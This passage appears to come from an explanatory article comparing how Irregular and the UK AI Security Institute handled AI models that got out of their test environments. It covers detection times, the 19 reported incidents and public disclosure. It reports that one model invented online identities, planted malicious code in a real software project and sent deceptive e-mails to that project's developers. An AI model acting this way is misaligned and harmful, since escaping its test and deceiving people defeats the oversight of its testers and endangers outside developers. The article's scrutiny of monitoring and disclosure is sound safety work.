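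Some models went too far. OpenAI says the institute counted 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Martin reports that the most alarming behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive e-mails to the project's developers. The institute later said it had found no resulting harm and had notified the people affected.

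| | Irregular | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Time until someone noticed | About six months | Three days |
| Who noticed | A client | Its own security monitoring |
| Time from learning of it to telling OpenAI | Two days | Six days |
| Number of incidents | Never published | 19 |

The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its findings by the next day. The Record notes that the institute's report named the models, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review.

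The comparison makes the institute look somewhat better than it should. Its test began four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when every tester had a fresh reason to watch for escapes. Irregular's trouble started in January, before any such warning. The institute also had reason to monitor its models' traffic because it knew they were online, while Irregular thought there was no traffic. Even three days of undetected activity is long enough to do damage.

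The difference in reporting is harder to excuse. By early August both organisations knew that models had got out of their tests, but only the institute told the public how often. The institute doesn't sell its tests, so the threat of losing customers can't explain its openness. It relies on developers to lend it their models, which might have tempted it to protect them, yet it published an account that embarrassed Anthropic. Its staff answer to ministers and Parliament, and it has no investors to alarm with a frank report. That seems to have made candour easier, though one incident at each organisation is weak evidence for a general rule about public bodies.

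### What other testing firms could learn from it

Irregular's failure shows that a valuable reputation and expert clients don't always make a contractor careful. We can't estimate from this one case how often they do, because testing firms that were careful didn't make the news.

For deterrence, the effect on Irregular's competitors matters more than the effect on Irregular, just as OSHA's press releases mattered mainly for workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited. A competitor that followed the news would have seen a small firm's name in headlines around the world for months. It would also have seen at least two of the firm's largest clients promise to stay, which suggests that a similar mistake might not ruin it. But Anthropic's new requirements may make such a mistake harder to overlook. The competitor could therefore reasonably expect a higher chance of detection and a smaller loss than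 it did before the summer.

Some competitors took the episode as a warning about their own methods. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that a firm could follow every best practice, but that "you probably need new best practices". The best sign that the scandal had made other contractors more careful would be one of them finding an open connection in its own tests and reporting it before a client or journalist did.
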